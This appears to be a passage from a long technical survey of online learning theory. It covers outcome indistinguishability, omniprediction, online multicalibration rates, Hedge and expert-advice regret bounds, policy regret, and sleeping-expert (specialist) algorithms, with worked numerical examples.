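Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from a different question: could anyone tell the predictor's world from the real one? For each case, let $\tilde y$ be a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability $f(x)$. A distinguisher $A$ examines a case with either its real or its simulated outcome, and accepts or rejects it. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for every $A$ in the class,

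$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y)\text{ accepts}] - \Pr[A(x,\tilde y)\text{ accepts}]\bigr| \le \varepsilon .$$

For the copied bits, a distinguisher can accept a pair whenever the copied bit differs from the free bit. It never accepts a real pair, but it accepts 18% of pairs simulated from the constant prediction of 0.9, so the constant predictor fails this test.

How demanding the condition is depends on what the distinguisher may see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival, with four levels of access:

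- **No access.** The board sees patients' files and outcomes but no predictions. Passing all such tests is essentially multiaccuracy.
- **Sample access.** It also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. This corresponds to multicalibration.
- **Oracle access.** It can ask for predictions about any patient, including ones outside the sample.
- **Code access.** It can read the program.

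For a group $S$, a distinguisher can accept when the patient is in $S$ and survives. Its acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ exactly when the average prediction in $S$ differs from the actual survival rate there, so passing this test for every group in the class gives multiaccuracy. With sample access, the distinguisher can also require that the prediction equal a given value $v$, which gives multicalibration.

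If the distinguishers are circuits of size $s$, a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for the no-access and sample-access levels. With oracle access and $q$ queries, the known construction needs size $s\,q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Some increase seems unavoidable, because a distinguisher can use the predictor's answers in its own computation. If the predictor must answer easy problems correctly for some patients, the distinguisher can use those answers to check the predictor's answers to harder problems for other patients, and then use these to check still harder ones. Under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of counting cliques in graphs, Dwork and colleagues prove that the predictor's running time cannot be a fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and $1/\varepsilon$. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, for example in courts, should at least be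 able to query the program.

A predictor can pass every test in the chosen class and still be wrong. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell the two groups apart. A prediction of 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although each patient's true probability of survival is either 0 or 1.

### From passing tests to good decisions

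Different users of a forecast have different loss functions. Suppose a patient has an illness with probability 0.3, and leaving the illness untreated incurs a loss of 10. The expected loss without treatment is 3, so a treatment with a loss of 1 is worth giving, but one with a loss of 5 is not. For a loss function $\ell$, let $k_\ell(p)$ be the action that minimizes the expected loss when the probability is $p$.

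In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) seek one predictor that serves all these users. A predictor $f$ is an *omnipredictor* for a class of losses and a class $\mathcal H$ of decision rules if, for every loss $\ell$ in the class, choosing $k_\ell(f(x))$ does nearly as well as the best rule in $\mathcal H$ for that loss. Users need no further data, because each user's $k_\ell$ depends only on that user's loss.

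Indistinguishability gives a three-step proof. For any rule $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$E[\ell(k_\ell(f(x)),y)] \;\le\; E[\ell(k_\ell(f(x)),\tilde y)]+\varepsilon \;\le\; E[\ell(h(x),\tilde y)]+\varepsilon \;\le\; E[\ell(h(x),y)]+2\varepsilon .$$

The first step replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, and the last step switches back. Both steps are valid if the predictor passes tests built from these losses and rules. The middle step holds because $f(x)$ is the true probability of $\tilde y$, so no rule has a lower expected loss on simulated outcomes than $k_\ell(f(x))$.

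Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration is enough for all convex losses that satisfy mild smoothness conditions. This covers the treatment example if partial treatment is allowed at proportional cost. Multicalibration may not be enough for nonconvex losses, or for rules that apply a threshold to functions in the class. An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best rule in $\mathcal H$, so its decisions may be poor if every rule in $\mathcal H$ is poor.

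Multicalibration is stronger than good decisions require. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) replace calibration at every predicted value with what they call proper calibration. This is equivalent to passing a test for each threshold $\theta$ that compares the errors of predictions below $\theta$ with the errors of those above it, so errors at nearby values can cancel. By combining proper calibration with multiaccuracy, they obtain an online algorithm whose regret against the best rule in $\mathcal H$, for any loss in a very broad class, is of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal H|}$ over $T$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can do much better even for a single known loss. For proper losses (those that reward honest forecasts) that also change gradually with the forecast, *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026)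 lowers the regret to order $T^{1/3}$.

### Online multicalibration

In the online version, cases arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. In round $t$ the forecaster sees the features $x_t$, chooses a distribution over forecasts and draws $p_t$ from it. The adversary may know the distribution but not the draw. After $T$ rounds, the error is

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal C}\;\sum_{v}\;\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v,\;x_t\in S}(y_t-v)\Bigr| .$$

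Defensive forecasting is one route to a bound on this quantity. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the usual rate of $T^{2/3}$. Suppose the forecaster knew the probability of a 1 in each round. If it announced these probabilities exactly and they were all different, each forecast would occur once, no errors would cancel, and the total could grow in proportion to $T$. So the forecaster rounds them to $m$ values, which adds an error of at most $1/m$ per round, or $T/m$ in total. Each value then occurs about $T/m$ times, and the sum of its outcomes deviates from its expected value by about $\sqrt{T/m}$ by chance, or $\sqrt{mT}$ over all $m$ values. The two errors are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, and each is then about $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, this means 100 values and an error of about 10,000 from each source. The minimax theorem then guarantees a strategy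 that does as well without knowing the probabilities.

For plain calibration, a forecaster can improve on $T^{2/3}$ error by sometimes misreporting the next probability. Suppose outcomes have averaged more than 0.6 on the rounds where it forecast 0.6. If the next probability is 0.58, forecasting 0.6 again cancels some of the old error on average. Dagan and colleagues (2025) used a combinatorial game to show that such cancellation beats $T^{2/3}$, by an unspecified amount. In the game, one player points to an empty cell on a line and the other marks it plus or minus, after erasing any minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The signs record the direction of accumulated error, and erasing them corresponds to canceling it. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better marking strategy and the first explicit exponent,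 0.662942288. Ignoring constants, this reduces the error by about 5% over a million rounds. Their proof shows only that a forecaster exists, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient one that also beats $T^{2/3}$.

Multicalibration can rule out this trick. The lower-bound construction in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* uses features that reveal the true probability of each outcome, and it sorts forecasts into three groups: those above that probability by at least a margin of order $T^{-1/3}$, those below it by at least that margin, and the rest. Errors within each of the first two groups have the same sign and cannot cancel, so if a fixed share of the forecasts fall in these groups, the error is at least of order $T \times T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$. If nearly all the forecasts fall in the third group, chance alone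 produces an error of that order.

These groups depend on the forecast as well as on the features. If a fixed number $k$ of groups depend only on the features, the forecaster can determine a case's groups before predicting. It can then run a separate calibrated forecaster for each of the $2^k$ combinations of groups, which preserves the rate for plain calibration. Twenty groups would require about a million forecasters. If the number of groups grows with $T$, even as slowly as $\log^3 T$, some classes again make an error of about $T^{2/3}$ unavoidable.

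| Problem | Best known upper bound | Best known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | $T^{0.66295}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Fixed number of groups, based on features only | as for plain calibration | as for plain calibration |
| About $\log^3 T$ groups, based on features only | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Three groups that also depend on the forecast | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The $T^{2/3}$ upper bounds date from 2025 and grow with the number of groups only as the square root of its logarithm.

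This difficulty remains even without an adversary. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, with random samples from a fixed population, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, the same rate as $T^{2/3}$ online. Plain calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, since a predictor can give everyone the overall average. For an error of 0.01, multicalibration needs roughly a million cases, compared with ten thousand for plain calibration. The gap appears only if the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

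A forecaster can do better than these worst cases on easier data. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that starts with a single forecast value and adds finer ones only where needed. An interval of width $w$ that the forecaster has used $N$ times contributes about $Nw$ in rounding error and $\sqrt N$ in chance error, so the algorithm splits the interval once $N$ reaches about $1/w^2$, when rounding error begins to dominate. Without groups, if the probability of a 1 stays constant except for $J-1$ changes, the total error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With four constant stretches in a million rounds, that is about 2,000, compared with 10,000 at the worst-case rate of $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm still guarantees the worst-case rate on every sequence.

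### Tests compared with conjectures

Multicalibration and partial hypotheses both require a forecast to be right only about chosen features. Calibration also enforces some partial hypotheses that nobody wrote down. Suppose an adversary picks the probability of a 1 in each round but must keep it between 0.6 and 0.8. Among the rounds given any one frequently used forecast, the share of 1s will also be between 0.6 and 0.8, apart from chance, so a calibrated forecaster cannot forecast 0.9 often. If the range depends on the features, the same argument works within groups that pick out the cases where each range applies.

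This argument, like Kosoy's, relies on convexity. If the probability must instead be either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, an adversary can alternate between the two ranges so that a constant forecast of 1/2, which lies in neither range, is perfectly calibrated.

Multicalibration still constrains a forecaster when a regularity breaks down. If the copied bits start to match the free bits only 70% of the time, the incomplete model that states the copying rule is false, and Kosoy's theorem no longer guarantees anything about it. A forecaster that is multicalibrated on "after a 0" and "after a 1" must still match the actual frequencies in both groups.

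This robustness comes with a weaker guarantee when the rule does hold. A bound of order $T^{2/3}$ allows a total error of about 460 over 10,000 rounds, and it keeps growing with the number of rounds. Defending against the copying gambler kept the total error below 6.7 forever. The bounds differ because the tests must allow for chance fluctuations in random data, whereas the gambler bets on a rule without exceptions.

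A designer can have both kinds of protection. If a group is defined by features, a case's membership is known before the forecast, so gamblers that test calibration within such groups can place bets that vary continuously with the price. The designer can put them in the same mixture as the copying gambler, whose bound depends only on its own weight. If the rule fails, the copying gambler loses at most its initial stake, and the calibration tests still apply.

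## Expert advice: competing with the best predictor in hindsight

Multicalibration requires forecasts to pass chosen tests on any data. The theory of expert advice also assumes nothing about the data, but it requires the learner's loss to be little more than that of the best predictor in a given pool. The predictors, called experts, may be complete models, other learning algorithms or people, and none of them has to be right.

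Sometimes the learners' models cannot all be right. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out, a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside the class. If both players use such a strategy, both assumptions are false.

### The protocol

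There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner gives expert $i$ a weight $w_{t,i}$, with the weights summing to one.
2. The adversary reveals a loss $\ell_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every expert.
3. The learner's loss is the weighted average $h_t = \sum_i w_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$.

A learner that has to follow a single expert can draw one at random using the weights, and $h_t$ is then its expected loss. If $L_{t,i}$ is the total loss of expert $i$ after $t$ rounds and $H_T$ is the learner's total loss after $T$ rounds, the regret against the best expert in hindsight is $H_T - \min_i L_{T,i}$.

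Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows why the random draw is necessary. If a learner picks one of two experts each round by a fixed rule, the adversary can give that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$, but the two experts together have also lost $T$, so one of them has lost at most $T/2$. Randomizing prevents this if the adversary must set the losses before the draw.

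Following the expert with the lowest loss so far can fail even without an adversary. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one expert has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In every round from the second on, the expert with the lowest loss so far incurs a loss of 1.

### Hedge and its regret bound

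The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, moves weight toward the leaders gradually:

$$w_{t,i} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,i}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}} .$$

The learning rate $\eta > 0$ determines how fast the weights respond. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the method to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

The proof of its guarantee follows the quantity $Z_t = \frac1N \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{t,i}}$, which starts at 1. In each round it changes by the factor

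$$\frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}} = \sum_i w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}} \le e^{-\eta h_t + \eta^2/8} .$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma for quantities between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors for all $T$ rounds gives $Z_T \le e^{-\eta H_T + \eta^2 T/8}$. But $Z_T$ is also at least $\frac1N e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best expert, because that expert's term is part of the sum. Combining the two and taking logarithms,

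$$H_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

$$H_T - L^* \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, T \ln N} .$$

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.136 and the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. An expert whose total loss is 20 higher than the leader's has about a fifteenth of the leader's weight. A million experts would raise the bound only to 83. For large $T$ and $N$, no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee. If the learner doesn't know $T$ in advance, it can lower its learning rate as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for this version, or 48 in the ten-expert example.

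### Bayesian inference as an expert algorithm

If the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, then $e^{-L_{t,i}}$ is the probability that expert $i$ gave to all the data so far. Hedge with $\eta = 1$ therefore assigns each expert its Bayesian posterior probability, as de Rooij and colleagues note.

A forecaster can also do something that a learner choosing among experts cannot, which is to average the forecasts themselves. Its loss is then $-\ln \sum_i w_{t,i}\, e^{-\ell_{t,i}}$, exactly minus the logarithm of the factor in the Hedge proof. Hoeffding's lemma is no longer necessary, and the $\eta T/8$ term disappears. If $w_i$ is the prior weight of expert $i$, this leads back to the Bayesian's regret bound from the copied-bits example, now in natural logarithms:

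$$H_T = -\ln \sum_i w_i\, e^{-L_{T,i}} \;\le\; L_{T,i} + \ln \frac{1}{w_i} .$$

With ten equally weighted experts, the regret is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, or 3.3 bits, for any number of rounds. Orabona proves a similar bound, $\ln(1/w_i)/\alpha$, for every loss $\ell$ such that $e^{-\alpha \ell}$ is a concave function of the forecast. For squared error on binary outcomes, $\alpha$ can be ½, so the regret with the same ten experts is at most 4.6.

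### Low regret without the copying rule

Suppose nine experts forecast the copied bits, and each assigns a fixed probability to a 1, from 0.1 for the first expert to 0.9 for the ninth. On typical data the ninth expert does best, losing about 9,380 bits over 10,000 pairs. The Bayesian mixture loses at most 3.2 bits more. But a forecaster that knew the copying rule and the frequency of the free bits would lose only about 4,690 bits.

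The mixture can never learn the rule, because an average of forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9 also lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Over the 10,000 pairs, the probabilities it gives to the wrong values of the copied bits add up to about 1,800, compared with less than 6.7 for the forecaster that defended against the copying gambler. A forecaster that learned the rule would also satisfy the regret bound, with thousands of bits to spare, but the bound doesn't require a forecaster to learn the rule.

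Adding a corrected copy of each expert, which follows the copying rule on the copied bits, adds only one bit of regret. Twenty rules would require about a million corrected versions of each expert. These would add only twenty bits of regret, but every version must still forecast every bit.

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, separate the cost of learning from the cost of having a poor class. They let the data come from any distribution $P$ in a class $\Phi$, while the benchmark is the best member of a smaller class $\Theta$. For a learner $Q$, the expected extra log loss compared with knowing $P$ is

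$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = D(P\,\|\,P_{\theta^*}) + \text{regret},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $P_{\theta^*}$ is the member of $\Theta$ closest to $P$. They find that the best achievable worst-case regret is about the same as if the data had come from $\Theta$ itself.

As a simple case, let $\Theta$ contain every coin with a constant bias, and let the data be 2,000 bits long. If the bits are tosses of such a coin, the best learner's worst-case expected regret against the true coin is about 5.1 bits. If an adversary chooses the bits, the best learner's regret against the best coin in hindsight is about 5.8 bits. Dropping the assumption that a coin generated the data therefore adds less than one bit of regret. For 1,000 pairs of copied bits, however, the other term, $D(P\,\|\,P_{\theta^*})$, is 469 bits, and it grows in proportion to the length of the data.

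Looking beyond $\Theta$ does little to reduce this kind of regret. Vituri and Feder report that, under certain regularity conditions, the optimal mixture concentrates around $\Theta$ even when the learner may use all of $\Phi$. For example, a learner that minimizes regret against a class of coins gains almost nothing by looking for a copying rule.

### Classes too large to list

Hedge needs a finite list of experts, but many hypothesis classes are infinite. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) reduces such a class to a finite list of experts. The reduction starts with a learner that updates only after a mistake and makes at most $L$ mistakes whenever some hypothesis in the class is always right. For every set $J$ of at most $L$ rounds, one expert runs this learner but lets it update only on the rounds in $J$.

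The best hypothesis is the one with the fewest errors on the actual data. If the original learner were run on only the rounds where this hypothesis is right, it would make at most $L$ mistakes. One of the experts has a set $J$ consisting of exactly these mistakes. It makes no other mistakes on those rounds, so in total it makes at most $L$ more than the best hypothesis. There are roughly $T^L$ experts, and Hedge's regret against the best of them is of order $\sqrt{T L \ln T}$. For $T = 1000$ and $L = 3$, there are about 167 million experts, and the regret against the best hypothesis is at most about 100. No learner can improve on the general rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

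*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) builds experts in a similar way for adversaries that must draw their data from a restricted family of distributions.

The reduction takes a lot of computation because it uses so many experts. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) therefore studies learners that aren't given the hypothesis class and can only query an oracle, for example one that returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a given data set. A gap remains between the best algorithms and the known lower bounds, and closing it may require algorithms that don't use this reduction.

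### Forecasting further ahead

Kosoy objected to unrealizable guarantees because data are usually too scarce for them to cover long-term forecasts. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2018) makes it possible to measure how much this matters. In its version of the game, every forecast is for the outcome $D$ steps ahead, so the learner waits $D$ steps to find out how good the forecast was.

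The learner can run $D$ separate copies of an ordinary expert algorithm and use them in turn. For daily forecasts a week ahead, one copy would forecast Mondays from earlier Mondays, another Tuesdays from earlier Tuesdays, and so on. Each copy plays an ordinary game of $T/D$ rounds, so with Hedge the total regret is at most

$$D \sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{T}{D} \ln N} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\, D\, T \ln N} .$$

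Korotin and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst case than this one if the copies are themselves optimal, even though each copy ignores most of the data. In their proof, an adversary repeats each outcome $D$ times in a row. The learner has to make all $D$ forecasts for a block before it sees any outcome from that block, so it learns no more from $T$ rounds than from $T/D$ rounds of the ordinary game. The bounds for ten experts are as follows.

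| Steps ahead | Regret bound after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until average regret is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | about 460 |
| 10 | 107 | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 339 | about 46,000 |

So Kosoy is right that expert methods need an amount of data proportional to the horizon. A Bayesian whose class contains the true model can rely on forecasts of any length once it has converged. But expert methods work for any fixed horizon, given enough rounds, and Kosoy's theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not guarantee faster learning at long horizons. Its advantage is that the forecasts for all horizons come from a single probability measure, whereas separate expert algorithms for different horizons may give contradictory forecasts.

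When the data are less adversarial, a learner can do better by pooling what it has seen. Korotin and colleagues also give an algorithm that keeps one set of weights and updates them with each loss as soon as that loss is known. For losses such as squared error, its worst-case bound is of order $\sqrt T$ instead of constant, but they consider it more practical.

### When actions change what comes next

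A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, so one day's outcome is enough to score every forecaster. But if the experts are policies (rules for choosing actions), an agent that follows one may not see what another would have earned. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), for example, the learner discovers an expert's mistake only if it followed that expert's advice. Its average regret can still go to zero, though learning from such feedback is slower.

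A more serious problem arises when today's action changes tomorrow's losses. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1,\dots,x_t$. The usual regret compares the learner's actions $X_1,\dots,X_T$ with a fixed action $y$ by replacing one action at a time, so the comparison loss in round $t$ is $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual actions while the learner secretly plays $y$. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had played $y$ from the start:

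$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y) .$$

The two measures can disagree completely. For example, suppose two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1/3 if both cooperate and 2/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 1. The learner's opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

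In any single round, the learner's loss is 1/3 lower if it defects than if it cooperates, whatever the opponent does. Hedge therefore moves nearly all its weight to defection, and the opponent then defects too. A learner that always defects loses about 666 over 1,000 rounds and has no regret in the usual sense, since cooperating with a defector would have been worse. But always cooperating would have lost only 333, so the defector's policy regret is 333 and grows in proportion to $T$. A learner that always cooperates has a usual regret of 333 and a policy regret of zero.

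Some adversaries force high policy regret on every learner. Arora and colleagues describe one whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. If the learner starts with a certain action $y$, its loss is 1 in every later round, and otherwise it is 0. With two actions, the adversary can choose $y$ to be the action the learner is more likely to play first. The learner's expected loss is then at least $(T-1)/2$, although always playing the other action would have given zero loss. The usual regret is zero because no action after the first round affects the loss.

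Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's losses depend only on the learner's current action and its last $m$ actions. The learner divides the rounds into blocks, plays a single action throughout each block and learns only from the block's average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary reacts as if the learner had always played that action. Against the copying opponent, where $m = 1$, a learner using long blocks finds that its average loss per round is about 1/3 when it cooperates and about 2/3 when it defects. For a fixed number of actions, this method has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the usual regret. Over a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

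Real environments often have much more memory than this, and competing with the best policy in hindsight is usually infeasible in environments with states. Robust bandits instead use the maximin value of the true partial hypothesis as the benchmark. Calculating this value requires knowing only what the hypothesis allows, not how the adversary would have responded to a different history of actions.

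## Specialists: experts that predict only on some rounds

Every expert in a Bayesian or Hedge mixture must predict on every round. The copying rule could therefore join such a mixture only as part of a complete model, and that model's losses on the free bits would count against the rule. A specialist, or sleeping expert, may abstain. It is called awake on the rounds when it predicts, and the learner has to match it only on those rounds.

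Avrim Blum proposed this setting in 1997, assuming that some specialists never err and that at least one of those is always awake. Freund, Schapire and colleagues dropped that assumption the same year in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. One of their applications was sorting news articles by topic, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. A specialist for a word predicts the topic when the word appears in an article and sleeps otherwise, so only a small fraction of the specialists are awake for each article.

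### Updating only the awake specialists

Specialist $i$ starts with a weight $w_{1,i}$, and the weights sum to one. Let $E_t$ be the set of specialists awake in round $t$, and let $x_{t,i}(y)$ be the probability that specialist $i$ gives to outcome $y$. The learner averages the awake forecasts:

$$p_t(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} w_{t,i}\, x_{t,i}(y)}{\sum_{i \in E_t} w_{t,i}} .$$

When the outcome $y_t$ arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by $x_{t,i}(y_t)/p_t(y_t)$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. The weighted average of these factors over the awake specialists is 1, so their total weight stays the same. If every specialist is always awake, this update is Bayes' rule.

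The bound takes two lines to prove. Adding up the logarithms of the factors for specialist $i$ gives

$$\ln \frac{w_{T+1,i}}{w_{1,i}} = \sum_{t \le T:\; i \in E_t} \bigl[ -\ln p_t(y_t) + \ln x_{t,i}(y_t) \bigr] .$$

The right side is the learner's log loss minus the specialist's, summed over the rounds when the specialist was awake. No weight can exceed 1, so this difference is at most $\ln(1/w_{1,i})$. The bound holds for all specialists at once and on every sequence, even if an adversary decides which specialists are awake.

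### The copied bits with a specialist

Suppose a copying specialist has a prior weight of 0.01, is awake only on the copied bits, and predicts with certainty that each one matches the free bit before it. The independent model has a prior weight of 0.99, is always awake, and gives 1 a probability of 0.9. On a free bit, only the independent model is awake, so the learner also gives 1 a probability of 0.9, and no weight changes. On a copied bit, a match raises the odds in favor of the copying specialist, by a factor of about 1.11 if both bits are 1 and 10 if both are 0.

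If one pair in ten is 00, the learner catches on quickly:

| Pairs seen | Weight of copying specialist | Forecast of a copied 0 after a free 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.286 |
| 20 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| 30 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

While the rule holds, the copying specialist has no loss, so the learner's total loss on all copied bits never exceeds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats (6.6 bits), whatever the free bits are. An error of $e$ adds a loss of $-\ln(1-e)$, which is at least $e$, so the errors also add up to at most 4.6. The copying gambler with the same weight gave the weaker bound of 6.6 because it kept part of its capital out of each bet. A specialist's weight behaves like the capital of a gambler who stakes all of it on each bet, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to the specialist's forecast.

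The copying specialist's certainty is dangerous if the rule can break. After 10,000 matching pairs, a single mismatch would add about 3,250 nats to this learner's loss, erasing its entire advantage over the independent model. The learner's total loss would still be within 0.01 nats of that model's, because the independent model started with a weight of 0.99. But the copying specialist's weight would drop to zero and never recover. A specialist that assigns probability 0.999 to a match avoids this. It loses about 10 nats over 10,000 matching pairs and only 6.9 nats on each mismatch.

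### Many rules at once

Specialists also make it cheap to handle many rules. Suppose twenty specialists state rules about twenty different kinds of bits, a general model is always awake, and all 21 have equal weights. Freund and colleagues prove a stronger form of the bound, in which $R_i$ is the learner's excess loss over specialist $i$ and $u$ is any probability distribution over the specialists:

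$$\sum_i u_i R_i \le \sum_i u_i \ln \frac{u_i}{w_{1,i}} .$$

If $k$ of the rules hold without exception, spreading $u$ evenly over them shows that the learner's total loss on all the bits they cover is at most $k \ln(21/k)$ nats, which is below 7.8 nats (about 11 bits) for every $k$. With complete models, the same protection required about a million corrected versions of the general model and up to 20 bits of regret. The forum post *a simple explanation of incomplete models* warns about this growth in the number of models.

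### Regret on subgroups

A specialist's awake rounds can also be those that concern a particular group of people. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, consider a lender that wants to predict well for every group of applicants, where groups may overlap. They make a copy of every prediction rule for each group, and each copy is awake only for members of its group. With losses between 0 and 1 and $N$ specialists in total, the regret on a group with $T_g$ members, measured against the best rule for that group, is then of order $\sqrt{T_g \ln N}$.

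With ten rules and twenty groups, there are 200 group copies and ten copies that are always awake. For a group of 1,000 people among 100,000 applicants, the regret is about 73, ignoring constants. The lender doesn't need a separate learner for every combination of group memberships.

This works because an error on one person counts equally in every group that person belongs to. Blum and Lykouris show that the goal can be impossible if each group's error is instead measured by the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. The weight of an error then depends on how many members of the group would repay, so the same error can count much more in one group than in another.

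Lenders also face one-sided feedback, since they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they grant the loan. One of the paper's remedies splits the applicants into phases and, in each phase, grants a loan to one applicant chosen at random to see whether it is repaid. In the example above, this raises the regret to about 500, half the size of the group. Two other methods have regret bounds that depend only on the group's own size and the number of groups, but here both bounds exceed the group's size of 1,000 and so guarantee nothing.

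When the data are random instead of adversarial, averaging the same algorithm's weights over the whole sample gives a single fixed predictor. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, find that this predictor improves much faster on some groups than the standard analysis suggests. With the 200 group copies and 10,000 cases from a group, the excess error is usually on the order of $\sqrt{\ln 200/10{,}000} \approx 0.023$, but on favorable groups it is on the order of $\ln 200/10{,}000 \approx 0.0005$. The learner doesn't need to know which groups are favorable.

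Roughly, a group is favorable if its best rule beats every other rule by a fixed margin in each subset of members who belong to exactly the same groups. Sun and colleagues prove that a margin on the group as a whole is not enough.

### When actions are unavailable

In the sleeping setting for decisions, the learner can choose only actions that are available in that round. For instance, a driver can't take a closed road. The specialist bound applies directly to *per-action regret*, which compares the learner with each action over the rounds when that action was available.

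However, low per-action regret can be a weak guarantee. Suppose roads A and B are open on 500 days, with a daily loss of 0 on A and 1 on B. On another 500 days, B and C are open, with a daily loss of 0 on B and 1 on C. A driver who takes A when it is open and C otherwise loses 500 in total. This driver has zero regret against every road, because the driver's total loss on the days a road is open equals that road's total loss, which is 0 for A and 500 each for B and C. But a driver who ranked the roads A, B, C and always took the highest-ranked open road would have lost nothing.

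Competing with the best ranking is computationally hard. According to *Dying Experts* (2019), Kanade and Steinke showed in 2014 that doing so efficiently would make it possible to learn DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions) efficiently from examples, which is a long-standing open problem in learning theory. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) shows that the problem is just as hard even if exactly one available action has zero loss in each round. It therefore proposes efficient algorithms for a weaker, approximate form of regret.

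Even per-action regret can be computationally hard to minimize when actions are built from parts, as a route is built from roads. A network can have exponentially many routes, too many for an algorithm to keep a weight for each. Efficient algorithms still exist if every road is always open, but Kale, Lee and Pál (2015) show in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that the problem becomes hard when roads can close.

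The proof starts from a rule of the form "at least one of these conditions holds", which may fit the data only approximately. It translates a rule about $n$ features into at most $n+1$ routes. Exactly one of these routes is open in each round, and its loss is 1 if the rule errs and 0 otherwise. An efficient learner with low regret against every route would therefore learn the rule efficiently, which would again solve the DNF problem. The result also holds without an adversary, when losses and closures are drawn together at random from a fixed distribution.

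In sleeping bandits, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) covers both sleeping actions and sleeping advisers. With $M$ advisers and $K$ actions, the regret against each adviser over the rounds when it is awake is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln M}$, the same as if all advisers and actions were always available. *Data-dependent Bounds with $T$-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees in Multi-Armed Bandits using Stability-Penalty Matching* (2025) gives per-action regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln K}$ for a suitable choice of tuning parameter, where $A$ is the largest number of actions available at once. This bound depends on $K$ only through a logarithm. With 100 actions, four available at a time and 10,000 rounds, it is about 430, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

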